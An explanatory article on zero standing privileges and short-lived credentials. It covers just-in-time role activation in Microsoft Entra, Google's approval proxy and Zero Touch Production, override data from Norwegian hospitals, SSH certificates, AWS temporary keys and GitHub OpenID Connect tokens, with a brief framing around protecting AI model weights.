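# Zero standing privileges and short-lived credentials

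## What is a standing privilege, and why do intruders want one?

Zero standing privileges is an approach to computer security in which no account has permanent rights over sensitive systems. People and programs receive rights when a task requires them, and software removes those rights after a set time. This is called just-in-time access. Organisations often combine it with short-lived credentials, which are certificates, tokens or keys that expire automatically after minutes, hours or a few days. Both measures limit how long a thief can use a stolen password or key. Without them, the thief can use it for as long as it works and its account keeps its rights, which may be years. This matters particularly to developers of frontier AI models, because a model's weights (the trained numbers that are enough to run it with ordinary software) are files, and a thief needs to reach them only once.

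Authentication establishes who is making a request by checking a password, key or fingerprint and tying the request to an account. Authorisation determines what that account may do. A privileged account, which may belong to a person or a program, can do things that ordinary users cannot, such as changing security settings, reading other people's files or creating accounts. A standing privilege is a right to act on a system that an account holds all the time, whether or not the right is being used.

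Suppose an administrator spends about two hours a week looking after a company's file servers. The administrator logs in with a cryptographic key stored on a laptop, and the account permanently belongs to a group with full control of the servers. In January, a malicious program copies the key. The IT department finds the program a week later and wipes the laptop, but nobody replaces the key because nothing shows that it was copied. In June, the thief, or someone who has bought the key, connects to a file server. The server accepts the key and grants full control because the account is still in the group. The intruder can now copy the files, switch off logging and create a second administrator account in case the first one stops working.

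The servers also hold credentials for other machines, such as passwords in scripts and keys for backup jobs, which an intruder can use to log in to those machines. Security engineers use "lateral movement" to mean an intruder's progress from the first compromised machine or account to others, and "foothold" to mean continuing control of any one of them.

The administrator needed full control for two of the week's 168 hours. For the other 166, about 99% of the time, that control was useful only to a thief. If the administrator had held it only for the two hours it was needed, the thief would very likely have used the key to get into an account that could do very little. To do more, the thief would have had to use the key during those two hours or obtain a grant of rights in the administrator's name.

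A delay of five months is plausible. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the most capable intruders as groups that pursue their aims repeatedly over an extended period. They establish and extend footholds, sometimes only to be in position to act later. A right that lasts for a year or more is far more useful to such a group than one that expires within a day.

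One Identity, a vendor of access-management software, cites two incidents of this general kind. At Uber in 2022, an attacker found highly privileged credentials on a network file share and used them to get at everything else. At Dropbox, attackers took over an account that belonged to a program and could take many kinds of action in the company's live systems. In both cases, the credentials were valuable because they still worked and the accounts still had their privileges, though neither summary establishes that temporary rights would have stopped the attack.

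The older remedy is least privilege, the principle that each account should have only the rights its work requires. It limits how much access an account gets but not how long that access lasts. CrowdStrike, another security vendor, also describes zero standing privileges as the principle that covers duration. Because the job of the administrator in the example requires full control of the file servers, the account may satisfy least privilege and still give a thief five months to use that control.

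### Account, right and credential

An organisation can put a time limit on the credential, the right or the account. Vendors sell all three as temporary access, but the effects differ. When only the credential expires, the account keeps its rights, while a time limit on the right doesn't stop the credential from working. Deleting the account ends its rights and makes its credential useless, but the privileged group it belonged to still exists.

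| What expires | What remains | What an intruder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The credential: the key works for eight hours, and the administrator fetches a new one each morning | The account and its place in the administrators' group | Nothing with an old key. Anyone who can fetch a new one, for instance by controlling the laptop, has full control at any hour |
| The right: the account leaves the administrators' group when the task ends | The account and its key | Log in as an ordinary user, look around and wait for the next grant |
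| The account: software creates it for the task and deletes it afterwards | The administrators' group and its other members | Attack another member of the group, or the software that creates the accounts |

NIST's basic standard for government contractors also keeps these things apart. In the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01*, an organisation creates, disables and removes accounts under one set of rules, and specifies each account's group and role membership and its privileges. A role is a bundle of rights that goes with a job. Ross and Pillitteri note that roles simplify administration because nobody has to assign rights person by person, but that they raise the risk when they include more rights than a member needs.

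Products also differ most from their advertising in how they handle roles. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that just-in-time access is not the same as zero standing privileges. It says most vendors only add a user temporarily to an existing role, and very few can create a set of rights for one task and delete it afterwards. How much this matters depends on the role. If membership lasts an hour and nobody belongs to the role in between, someone who steals the user's key gains no permanent rights. During that hour, however, the user or the thief has every right in the role, however small the task. The article also accepts that some shared privileged accounts will always be necessary for configuring systems and for emergencies, such as the recovery from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update disabled Windows computers around the world.

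### From Kerberos tickets to zero standing privileges

Expiring credentials came decades before expiring access rights. In the 1980s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Kerberos, a login system for a campus full of shared workstations. A user typed a password once and received a ticket from a central server. Other services accepted the ticket until it expired, typically some hours later, so a stolen ticket was of little use the next day. The user's password and access rights did not expire with the ticket, so an administrator could get a new ticket each morning and keep the same rights.

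Password vaults came later, as part of products called privileged access management. A vault stores the passwords of powerful accounts, releases one to an employee who has a reason to use it, and changes it afterwards. This keeps staff from storing administrator passwords in notebooks and scripts, and a stolen password stops working once the vault changes it. But the account keeps its rights at all times, so an intruder who reaches it another way, such as through a session that is already open, bypasses the vault. Remediant (2019), a company selling an alternative, made this criticism in a press release, saying that permanent privileged access lets intruders move laterally "even with a password vaulting solution in place". The company had a product to promote, but the reasoning is sound, because changing an account's password doesn't reduce what the account can do.

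Gartner, the research and advisory firm, prompted that press release with its report *Remove Standing Privileges Through a Just-In-Time PAM Approach* (PAM stands for privileged access management). The report brought the term "zero standing privileges" into general use in the industry. It also forecast that by 2022, 40% of privileged access activity would use zero standing privileges through just-in-time elevation, as quoted in the report's listing on Bitpipe (2020), a library of industry reports.

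The forecast measures a share of activity, which is a poor guide to safety. Suppose a company has 100 administrators and moves the busiest 20 to just-in-time access. If those 20 do 40% of the privileged work, the company has met Gartner's figure, but an intruder could still find 80 accounts with permanent rights. Counting the accounts that hold privileged rights while nobody is using them would better measure what an intruder could gain.

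Only rough evidence shows how far organisations have come since then. Gartner's *2022 Planning Guide for Identity and Access Management*, written for the year of the forecast, still listed zero standing privileges among the basic practices that security teams should quickly finish introducing. A later Gartner report, in an edition that the vendor ARCON dates to October 2023, repeated the recommendation. Xage's *Gartner Report* page quotes its finding that the risk from excessive and standing privileges "remains high, even with PAM tools in place". One Identity wrote that Gartner was promoting zero standing privileges as a top priority in 2025. Three of these four statements are available publicly through companies that sell products for reducing standing privileges, and none gives a number of organisations, accounts or sessions, so they neither confirm nor refute the 40% figure. But Gartner,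 the main advocate of the practice, was still urging customers to adopt it six years later, so it had probably not become routine. The Cloud Security Alliance's complaint about products also suggests that some buyers who believe they have adopted it have adopted only part of it.

### Non-persistence and NIST's requirements

NIST Special Publication 800-160 volume 2, a guide to building systems that keep working under attack, lists fourteen techniques. One is the broader principle of non-persistence, which means creating and keeping information, services and connections only as needed or for a limited time. Another is privilege restriction, which limits what users and programs may do according to their attributes and circumstances. One form of it raises or lowers privileges as conditions change. Just-in-time access belongs under privilege restriction in NIST's scheme, although the idea of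 non-persistence extends naturally to rights.

The two techniques protect the file server in different ways. If the company rebuilds the server from a clean copy every night, any malicious program the thief installs in June is gone by the next morning, but the thief can log in again with the same key. If the company instead removes the administrator's permanent right, the key loses most of its usefulness, but a malicious program already on the server keeps running.

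NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes non-persistence as control SI-14. According to UpGuard's *SI-14* summary, the control is not part of any baseline, the sets of controls that NIST recommends as a starting point, so an organisation has to choose to add it. Ross and Pillitteri write that a component that exists briefly gives attackers less time to begin and complete an attack. Periodic replacement also works without anyone first establishing that a compromise has occurred, "which may be difficult or impossible". They add that replacement should be frequent enough to stop an attack from spreading, but not so frequent that the system becomes unstable.

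The argument about detection also applies to rights and credentials, and it is probably the best reason to make them expire. Revocation, which means cancelling a credential or grant before it expires, depends on somebody noticing a theft. In the example nobody noticed, but an expiry date would have worked anyway.

NIST has drawn a stricter set of requirements from this catalogue for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information connected with critical programmes or high-value assets. Pillitteri and Ross (2026) completed the final version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (SP 800-172 Revision 3), in May 2026, following a last public draft in 2025. NIST listed expanded access control requirements among the main changes from the previous revision. The Secure Controls Framework, an industry catalogue that maps standards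 onto one another, reproduces the final wording, and several of the requirements are closely related to standing privileges.

Under requirement 03.01.01E, unchanged from the draft, an organisation must enforce dual authorisation for privileged commands or other actions that it specifies. This is a form of two-party approval, in which a second person must authorise a request before it takes effect. Ross and Pillitteri explain that it reduces the risk from insiders and from outsiders who have obtained an insider's credentials. They advise rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and weighing the danger of delay where safety demands an immediate response. The rule does not limit how long a right lasts, so an administrator could hold full control permanently and still comply if a colleague approved each of the specified commands.

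Attribute-based access control, requirement 03.01.09E, comes closer. The system decides on access using rules about the person, the action, the resource and the circumstances, which can include the time of day. Ross and Pillitteri's discussion in the draft allows for users to receive privileges in advance or to be "dynamically granted access to a protected resource". A company could therefore write a rule that admits an engineer only while an approved task is open, or one that admits every storage administrator at all times. Either rule would meet the requirement.

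Requirement 03.14.15E covers non-persistent components and services. The organisation selects which ones to include, and must start them from a known state and terminate them at the end of a session or at a chosen frequency. The requirement applies to machines and software, not to the rights of the people who use them. Requirement 03.05.05E forbids the use of cached authenticators, the copies of login secrets that a computer keeps for later use, after a set period. The organisation or the contracting agency sets that period, and NIST specifies no maximum.

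SP 800-172 Revision 3 permits just-in-time rights but does not require them. None of the sixteen access-control requirements in the final version requires organisations to make privileged rights temporary, and neither does any requirement in the draft's complete list, which covers seventeen families. The document binds a contractor only where a federal agency writes it into a contract or other agreement, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect agencies to select every requirement. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), counts 80 new requirements and 12 withdrawn ones. It adds that the top level of the US Department of Defense's certification scheme for contractors will still rest on 24 requirements from the 2021 version until the department makes new rules.

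## How does just-in-time access work, and do people use it as intended?

NIST leaves the choice to each organisation, so one that wants temporary rights has to build or buy a procedure for granting them. Microsoft sells a widely used one, Entra Privileged Identity Management, as part of its service for managing staff accounts. Google built its own for the engineers who look after its production systems, the machines that serve its users. A user of Microsoft's product normally receives a role for a limited period, while a Google engineer may receive permission to run one particular command once.

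### One request from start to finish

An organisation first has to decide who may request which access. Microsoft separates "active" assignments, whose holders have a role's rights all the time, from "eligible" ones, whose holders must activate the role before using it. An active assignment to a powerful role is a standing privilege. The organisation can require anyone activating an eligible role to complete a multifactor login (such as a password plus a confirmation on a phone), give a business reason or get another person's approval.

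Suppose the company in the earlier example has moved its file servers to Microsoft's cloud and made its administrator eligible for the role that controls them. A disk fills up, and the administrator has to free some space.

The administrator signs in and confirms the login on a phone, which shows that somebody has both the password and the phone. A malicious program already running on the laptop can still wait for the login and then make its own requests, because this check doesn't detect it.

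Microsoft asks users to give a reason on the request form, and lets them narrow the scope to particular resources and choose a later start time. It advises them to request only the resources they need, but this is optional, and people in a hurry may not bother. A typed reason is weak evidence because "maintenance" fits almost any request. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend a structured justification that software can check, namely the number of a bug report, support ticket or customer case. For example, if a support worker opens a customer's payment details, the software can confirm that the case belongs to that customer, so a thief would have to find or invent a matching case.

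Software then compares the request with the organisation's policy. In Entra, Microsoft attaches the rules on approval, authentication and maximum duration to the role, so they are the same for everyone who activates it. The role may still be far too broad for the job, with rights over backups and network settings when the administrator only has to delete some files. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* describes a partial remedy, which is to let someone eligible for a powerful role activate a weaker one. A person eligible to be a Contributor, who can change things, can ask to be a Reader, who can only look at them, and the Contributor role's approval rule and time limit still apply. This limits the damage from a mistake or from an intruder who takes over the session partway through, but not from an intruder who makes the request, since they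 will choose Contributor.

If the role needs approval, the system emails every approver and holds the request until one of them answers, according to Practical 365's *Don't Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight*. Approvers may be asleep when the request arrives, or may approve it without reading it.

The administrator now receives the role for two hours, connects and deletes some old files. What the company can later find out depends on how the administrator connected. Barrett and colleagues point out that a company can learn little from a log that records only that someone opened an interactive session, in which they could type any command. Some companies use tools that record the typed commands, but a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of them.

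When the two hours are up, the system removes the role. If the removal fails, perhaps because a server was unreachable, nobody is likely to report it, because the access still works. A separate program can catch such failures by regularly comparing the rights accounts hold with the grants still open. Even when the removal succeeds, an open session can keep the old rights, because many systems check a user's group membership only at login. To prevent that, the company has to close connections when the grant ends or recheck the user's rights before each command. Even then, anything the user created during the session remains, including any second administrator account an intruder added.

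### Activating a role, joining a group or creating a right

In Entra's basic method, staff activate a dormant role. A company can also give the rights to a group and let software add people to it for a limited time. Microsoft supports combinations of the two methods. Staff can activate their membership of a group that always has the role, or belong to the group permanently and activate the role. In a more demanding design, software creates the right, or a whole account, for the task and deletes it afterwards.

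| Design | Before the request | During the grant | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating a dormant role | The role exists, and the user is permanently eligible for it | The user has every right in the role, within the chosen scope | The role and the eligibility remain |
| Joining a group | The group holds its rights permanently, but the user is not a member | The user has every right of the group, including any that someone added for another purpose | The group and its rights remain |
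| Creating a right or account | Only the software that can create it exists | The user has what the software created for this task | Nothing remains if deletion works, except the software and its power to create more |

Critics say that activating a dormant role does not amount to zero standing privileges, because the administrator still has a permanent right to obtain access to the servers. A thief who controls the administrator's laptop can open the request form, type "routine maintenance" and activate the role. If activation requires nothing that the laptop can't supply, that right is nearly as useful to the thief as permanent access, and the company has gained only a minute's delay and a log entry.

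This is correct for roles that users can activate on their own. The argument applies equally to rights created from nothing, because a thief who can ask for a dormant role can also ask the software to create a new right. In either case, stopping the thief takes something outside the laptop, such as a security key that somebody has to touch, a ticket that somebody else opened, or a colleague who refuses the request. However, if the request succeeds, the thief gets much less when each right is created for a single task.

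Some administrators can also bypass the approval step on ready-made roles. Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation*, a check based on an industry benchmark for configuring Entra, warns that approval applies only when eligible users activate a role. Someone with the power to assign roles can make an account's assignment active directly, without approval. In Entra, the Privileged Role Administrator has that power and can also change the approval settings. The benchmark therefore tells companies to require approval for activating this role and to name at least two approvers. If a company requires approval for its file-server role but leaves someone permanently in the Privileged Role Administrator role, it still has standing privilege, because that person can turn the approval rule off.

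### A second person's approval

Google's engineers do much of their administrative work by typing commands, and a wrong word in some of those commands can shut down a service. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* includes Google's case study of its Tool Proxy, a program that sits between the engineers and the servers. To stop a job on Google's computing clusters, an engineer sends the command to the proxy, which records it and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy then waits for approval from a member of a second group, the administrators' leads. If someone approves, the proxy runs the command and returns the result. Google configured the servers to refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers can't normally bypass the proxy.

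The approver here sees the command itself. In a system like Entra, the approver sees a request to hold a role for a while, and has to trust the requester with whatever they do in that time. Barrett and colleagues write that people often use approval for broad access, such as joining a group that can reach production, but that an approver can be much more confident about a single narrow action.

They write that having a second person review requests deters insiders and thieves, and may catch honest mistakes. An attacker also has to compromise another employee or disguise the request well enough to pass review.

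That last benefit is smaller if both employees use the same kind of computer. Barrett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can break into one centrally managed workstation can probably break into several, and could then make the request on one and approve it on another. To prevent this, Google has the requester also confirm risky operations on a phone with tighter security. This defends against an attacker who controls many workstations, but on its own it doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who will just confirm the request. Requiring both the phone and a second person protects against most of both threats.

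Approvers may also grant requests without questioning them. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who doesn't feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them. They consider an approval system of little value unless people can say no, and add that audits can also "become rubber stamps". Software can make it easier to approve requests without checking each one. Microsoft, for example, lets approvers accept requests in bulk.

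How often approvers grant bad requests is unknown. Google's published accounts don't report what share of requests approvers refuse or how long they spend on each. A refusal rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because approvers who refuse almost nothing may be careless or may have honest colleagues. A company could learn more by occasionally planting a request that any attentive approver should reject, much as security teams send staff fake phishing emails. Until someone publishes the results of such a test, it is safer to treat approval as a strong obstacle to an intruder who doesn't understand the work but a weaker one to an insider who can write a plausible request.

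### Google's Zero Touch Production

The Tool Proxy is part of a wider programme called Zero Touch Production, which requires every change to production to be made by automation, checked by software beforehand or made through an audited emergency route. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google reliability engineers, explains the motive by calculating the risk of human error. A healthy on-call rotation for one service has 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400. If each person has a probability *p* of making a mistake that causes a major outage, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one such outage among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, this is about 1.4% for 14 people and about 75% for 1,400.

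The same formula works for stolen credentials, where *p* is the chance that a thief gets hold of a given person's login. A large organisation should therefore expect some thefts even if every employee is careful. Time limits help less with mistakes, because an engineer who types the wrong server name holds a valid grant at the time. A check by software or by a colleague might catch the error.

Google's best-known figure is an estimate that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of outages. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, staff set criteria for the kinds of outage that the programme could affect, applied them to a sample of post-mortems (the reports that engineers write after an outage) and extrapolated to the rest. The talk gives the result as a share of outages "in scope", while the book gives it as a share of all the outages that Google evaluated. If those are different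 groups, the share of all Google's outages could be well below 13%. The estimate was also made in hindsight, and it covers the whole programme, including automation and limits on how fast a change can spread. It is decent evidence that removing people's direct access to production prevents accidents, but it doesn't measure how many intrusions temporary rights prevent.

Beekley and Bird (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, describe what the rule looks like on one team, which runs security services. The engineers must use the highest available of four routes:

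1. Automation makes the change with no human involvement.
2. A person starts a tool that allows only certain steps.
3. A person asks a colleague to approve a specific command, giving a reason, and may then run it once.
4. In an emergency, if the other routes can't do the job, a person changes production directly.

Beekley and Bird say that approval on the third route takes about a minute. After the team began enforcing the policy at the start of 2022, its use of that route fell by half from the previous year, and "zero people" on the team could change production alone outside the emergency procedure. They decided not to write software to replace a few unusual credentials, because doing it by hand takes perhaps a couple of hours a year. An engineer still replaces them with a colleague's approval.

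The team reports its own results and gives no figures for outages or break-ins. But the fall in manual requests matters for approval as well as safety, because a colleague who sees two requests a week can read them properly. Few companies are likely to be in this position. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a talk for security practitioners, observed that engineers commonly end up touching production every day, even at companies with strong security programmes.

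### When the exception becomes routine

The best numbers on how people behave come from hospitals. Most secure systems refuse access when it is unclear whether a user is authorised. In a hospital, a refusal could harm a patient, so the record system lets staff override it. Norwegian hospitals have two overrides, emergency access and self-authorisation. Self-authorisation is for ordinary, lawful work that the access rules don't cover. The employee picks a reason from a list, and the record opens.

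Rostad and Edsberg examined the access logs of one hospital's record system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit* (2006). Staff overrode the access controls so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered the overrides exceptions. The logs were too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, to audit for misuse.

Rostad later analysed a month of logs from eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff authorised themselves 54,096 times, or 17% of all record views, and used emergency access 67 times, according to Hystad's 2014 master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review, cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through self-authorisation.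 That is compatible with 17% of views, since a record counts towards the half even if only one of its many views was self-authorised.

Hystad also obtained two months of logs from Sørlandet hospital trust, which had about 6,600 users and had recently introduced a newer system meant to base access on decisions about a patient's care, not just the employee's job. Staff still used the overrides 33,577 times in August and September 2013, and only 180 of those were emergency access. The most common reason was internal control and quality assurance (10,031 times), followed by enquiries from the patient's clinician (6,733) and follow-up work (4,844). Senior doctors averaged 7.6 overrides each, while the 588 secretaries averaged 19.9, which adds up to roughly a third of the total.

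These figures mostly reflect office staff doing their jobs under rules that didn't fit the work, not snooping. But so many overrides make real snooping very hard to detect. Sørlandet had nearly 17,000 overrides a month. Spending five minutes reviewing each would take about 1,400 hours a month, or the full-time work of nine people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis that simulated such a review, also concluded that a large hospital could not check the whole log, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job.

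The reviewers could not rely on the stated reasons either. Hystad cites a 2008 study at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, in which a third of the most frequent users of self-authorisation did not choose a reason deliberately. The researchers interviewed 17 heavy users. About half found the procedure irritating and the others considered it something one gets used to, and neither reaction suggests that they thought before clicking.

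Emergency overrides in healthcare show a similar pattern. Australians can restrict access to their national health record, but healthcare staff can override the restrictions in an emergency. Government News, citing an Australian National Audit Office audit, reported that staff did so 205 times in March 2019, up from 80 in July 2018, and used the function as intended in only 8.2% of cases. Some of the other uses may have been harmless, since a clinician who presses the button on an unrestricted record gains no extra access. Nurses can also override the locked cabinets that dispense medicines on wards, which skips the pharmacist's check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, found many studies of unnecessary overrides. Suggested causes include queues at the cabinet and confusion about when an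 override is allowed.

Hospitals have tried two remedies. One is to use software to select which record views to check. In a pilot that ended in 2012, Oslo University Hospital scored about 7.3 million record views against patterns that might indicate snooping. Only 150 received especially high scores, and managers followed up 29 of them. That is a manageable number, although the scores can't show how many improper views looked normal.

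The other remedy is to make overrides unnecessary. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that access rules should follow the process of care, so that the people who will be involved in a patient's treatment have access when they need it. Rostad also proposed adding six reasons to the list. The system at Sørlandet already had equivalents of four of them, but Hystad's panel of staff still ranked the shortage of suitable reasons and the shortage of rules that grant access automatically as the two biggest problems. Only better rules reduce the number of overrides, since a longer list mainly improves the log.

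An engineering team is in a better position than a hospital because far fewer of its tasks are a matter of life and death, and it can write tools for recurring tasks. But a company that introduces just-in-time access with roles that don't fit people's work should expect the Norwegian result, with thousands of requests giving "maintenance" as the reason and no way to tell which one came from an attacker.

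### The cost of waiting

Requests and reviews both take time. Hystad's panel of staff at Sørlandet ranked ten problems, four of which involved extra time, including having to authorise themselves too often and needing too many keystrokes to do it. Waiting for approval may take a minute, as Beekley and Bird report, or a whole night if the only approver is asleep. Reviewers are also short of time. *Third-Party Access Cybersecurity Threats and Precautions* (Gellert, Borgasano and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 209 people responsible for IT security in healthcare organisations in four countries. Sixty per cent said their organisations did not routinely monitor outside firms' access to sensitive information, and the reasons included a lack of resources (48%). Imprivata, which sells access-management products, helped to design the survey.

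Delay and inconvenience can undo the security benefit of temporary access by leading organizations to grant more standing access. When the Sørlandet hospital trust introduced its new system in 2012, users said the frequent overrides were cumbersome. The trust responded by giving staff wider permanent access than it had planned, partly to protect patients and partly to reduce the overrides.

Close monitoring can also deter people from using access they need. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading information they should have read for their work. An engineer would be making the same mistake by hesitating to open a production system during an outage for fear of having to explain it later.

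The usual reply to complaints about delay is to require approval only for the requests that deserve it. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to classify access by the damage it could do, and in their example only the most sensitive class has no permanent access. In Entra, a company can leave approval off for a low-risk role, so users get the role as soon as they pass a login check and give a reason. The critics' objection to dormant roles still fully applies to a role like this, so skipping approval makes sense only if a thief could do little with the role.

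For urgent work, a company can grant rights by schedule. Barrett and colleagues give the example of engineers who receive access for the length of their on-call shift, so they don't need to wake anyone at night to get it. In the rotation that Czapiński and Wolafka describe, two of the 14 people are on call at a time, so only one account in seven would have the rights at any moment. However, a thief who has taken over an engineer's laptop can wait for that engineer's shift. If two people are on call together, the company can add protection by having each approve the other's riskier commands, but a small firm with one person on call can't do this.

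Some of the lost time comes from refusals that nobody understands. Barrett and colleagues suggest that when the system refuses a user who already has some privileges, it should issue a code that the user can pass to the support team or use to request temporary access. They would not give everyone a full explanation, since an attacker could use it to work out the access rules.

The system that grants access can also fail, possibly in the same outage that engineers are trying to fix. Czapiński and Wolafka say that if Google's approval service fails, an engineer should contact the team that runs it or ask to act alone and give a reason, a request that should probably alert the security staff. If the proxy fails, the engineer should ask for temporary membership of the groups that have direct access to production. Google therefore keeps the older, broader form of access in reserve. Barrett and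 colleagues would restrict emergency access to the reliability engineers, test it regularly and, where it bypasses the checks on users' devices, allow it only from rooms with extra physical security. Attackers may also try to steal the credentials for emergency access, so these need their own protection.

To keep engineers from using the emergency route for convenience, Google reviews its uses and relies on there being few enough to discuss. On Beekley and Bird's team, someone from a central group asks after each use whether there was a good reason. Other teams review the past week's cases at a regular meeting. Barrett and colleagues prefer coworkers as reviewers because they know the work and can notice when someone keeps opening a system without needing it. If the same legitimate task keeps coming up, the team needs a safer tool for it.

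## How are short-lived certificates and tokens issued and checked?

Once a company has granted a request, the engineer's computer needs a credential that the server will accept only for a limited time. Most short-lived credentials depend on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes one character of the message, such as a digit of the expiry date, the check fails, and only the private key can produce a new signature that passes. A server that holds the issuer's public key can therefore check a credential without contacting the issuer, but it can't detect that a credential has been stolen unless somebody reports the theft to it.

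### Logging in to a server with an SSH certificate

Engineers usually log in to remote servers with Secure Shell (SSH). Each server normally keeps a list of the public keys it accepts, and the engineer's computer signs the login request with the matching private key. Facebook's *Scalable and secure access with SSH* explains why this fails at a company with thousands of servers and engineers. Staff have to manage every engineer's key on every server, and the lists often come to include keys that nobody recognises. A central login service would solve that, but if it broke down, engineers couldn't log in to repair it.

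With certificates, each server needs only one public key, which belongs to the company's certificate authority, the service that signs certificates. OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, has supported certificates since 2010, and Miller's *SSH Certificate Format* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes their contents. Suppose the company in the earlier example issues its administrator a certificate for one working day:

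1. The administrator's computer creates a key pair and sends the public key to the certificate authority. The private key stays where it is.
2. The authority checks who is asking and what the company's policy allows, then fills in a certificate and signs it.
3. The administrator connects to a file server. The computer sends the certificate and signs the login request with the private key.
4. The server checks both and opens a session or refuses.

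| Field | Value in the example | What the server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | The administrator's new key | Uses it to check the signature on the login request |
| Identifier | The administrator's name | Writes it in the log |
| Principals (the names the certificate is good for) | "zone-fileservers" | Looks for at least one name that it accepts for the requested account |
| Valid after, valid before | 09:00 and 17:00 today | Compares them with the clock |
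| Critical options | Connections from one address only | Refuses connections from anywhere else |
| Signature | Made by the certificate authority | Checks it with the authority's public key |

The certificate doesn't need to be secret, because a thief who copies it without the private key can't sign a login request. But if the private key is stored in an ordinary file, a malicious program can copy both and use them from another computer until the certificate expires at 17:00, unless an option such as the address restriction prevents it.

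Under Miller's rules, a server must refuse a certificate that contains a critical option it doesn't recognise, so old software can't ignore a restriction. The critical option force-command limits the certificate to a single command. A company could use it to put an approved command into the credential, with much the same effect as Google's Tool Proxy.

The certificate authority's policy sets a certificate's lifetime, since the format does not require a short one. One of Miller's examples is valid from 2011 to 2039, and a special value removes the end date altogether. The certificate in Facebook's worked example lasts a week, but the company advises anyone with an automated authority to consider lifetimes such as 24 hours.

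Facebook also kept these certificates off laptops, because it could not fully control what employees ran on them. Engineers first logged in to a bastion host, a closely guarded machine between them and the production servers. It accepted connections only from trusted networks and required a second login factor. A program on the bastion then fetched a certificate listing the zones the engineer could enter. Engineers often logged in to production as root, the account with full control of a server, but the log still recorded whose certificate they had used. This example dates from 2016, so the company's practice may have changed.

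### Temporary keys for a cloud role

Cloud customers mostly manage their systems by sending requests to the provider, which must decide whether to carry out each one. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), a user can take on a role for a limited time by asking its token service for temporary keys.

In an example from AWS's *Request temporary security credentials*, a user who already has valid AWS credentials requests a role called "demo". The request names the session "John-session", sets its length to 1,800 seconds and includes a policy that allows only actions on S3, Amazon's file storage service. The token service returns an access key ID, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. Unlike the private key in an SSH login, this secret key comes from the issuer. The user's software signs each request with the secret key and attaches the session token, which AWS uses to confirm that the temporary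 keys are valid.

The session can do only what both the role and the policy in the request allow. If the role can read ten file stores and start new servers, John-session can read the ten stores but can't start a server, because the policy covers only storage. A requester can use the policy to narrow the role's rights but not to add to them. A program with broad rights can therefore start a small task and give it keys for only the files it needs.

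The weak point in this example is that the user must already have AWS credentials. If those credentials are a permanent key stored in a file, a thief who copies the file can request new temporary keys whenever the old ones expire. AWS can also require a code from the user's login device, which helps when a person makes the request but doesn't work for a program that runs unattended.

### A build job that stores no secret

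Software companies use automated jobs to test new code and install it on their servers. A job that installs code in the cloud needs cloud credentials, and companies have often stored a permanent key with the service that runs the job. GitHub, which stores code and runs such jobs, offers an alternative based on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another.

GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the exchange. An administrator first configures a cloud role to accept GitHub-signed tokens that meet certain conditions. When the job runs, it requests a token from GitHub. GitHub can identify the job without a password because its own system manages the job.

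The token is a short piece of signed text with named fields. The issuer field identifies GitHub. In GitHub's example, the subject is "repo:octo-org/octo-repo:environment:prod", meaning a job for the production environment of the octo-repo code repository. The audience field names the intended recipient, and two more fields give the issue and expiry times, which are 300 seconds apart. The job sends the token to the cloud provider. If the provider is AWS, its token service checks the signature with GitHub's published public key, compares the fields with the role's conditions and returns the same kind of temporary keys as in the John-session example. The job needs no AWS credentials to make this request.

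This removes the stored key, but the company's security depends on how carefully the administrator wrote the conditions. If the conditions name only the organisation, a job in any of its repositories can obtain the role. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* tells customers to set at least one condition, because otherwise untrusted repositories could request access.

Even a precise condition could fail if someone else took over a name. If octo-org gave up its GitHub name, a stranger could register it and create a repository called octo-repo. The stranger's jobs could then produce the same subject as the original jobs, and a cloud role that still trusted that subject would accept them. For repositories created after July 15, 2026, GitHub adds permanent ID numbers for the owner and repository to the subject. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in, rename them or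 transfer them.

The token also shows only where the job ran, not whether its code was safe. A malicious software library that a build job downloads and runs may be able to request the same token.

### How a program gets its first credential

GitHub can identify a job because it runs the job, but a program on a company's own server has no such platform to identify it. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes the usual chain, in which a vault holds the database password, a token opens the vault, the build system delivers the token, and the build system logs in with a password. Engineers call the last secret in such a chain "secret zero", and adding another vault only moves it elsewhere.

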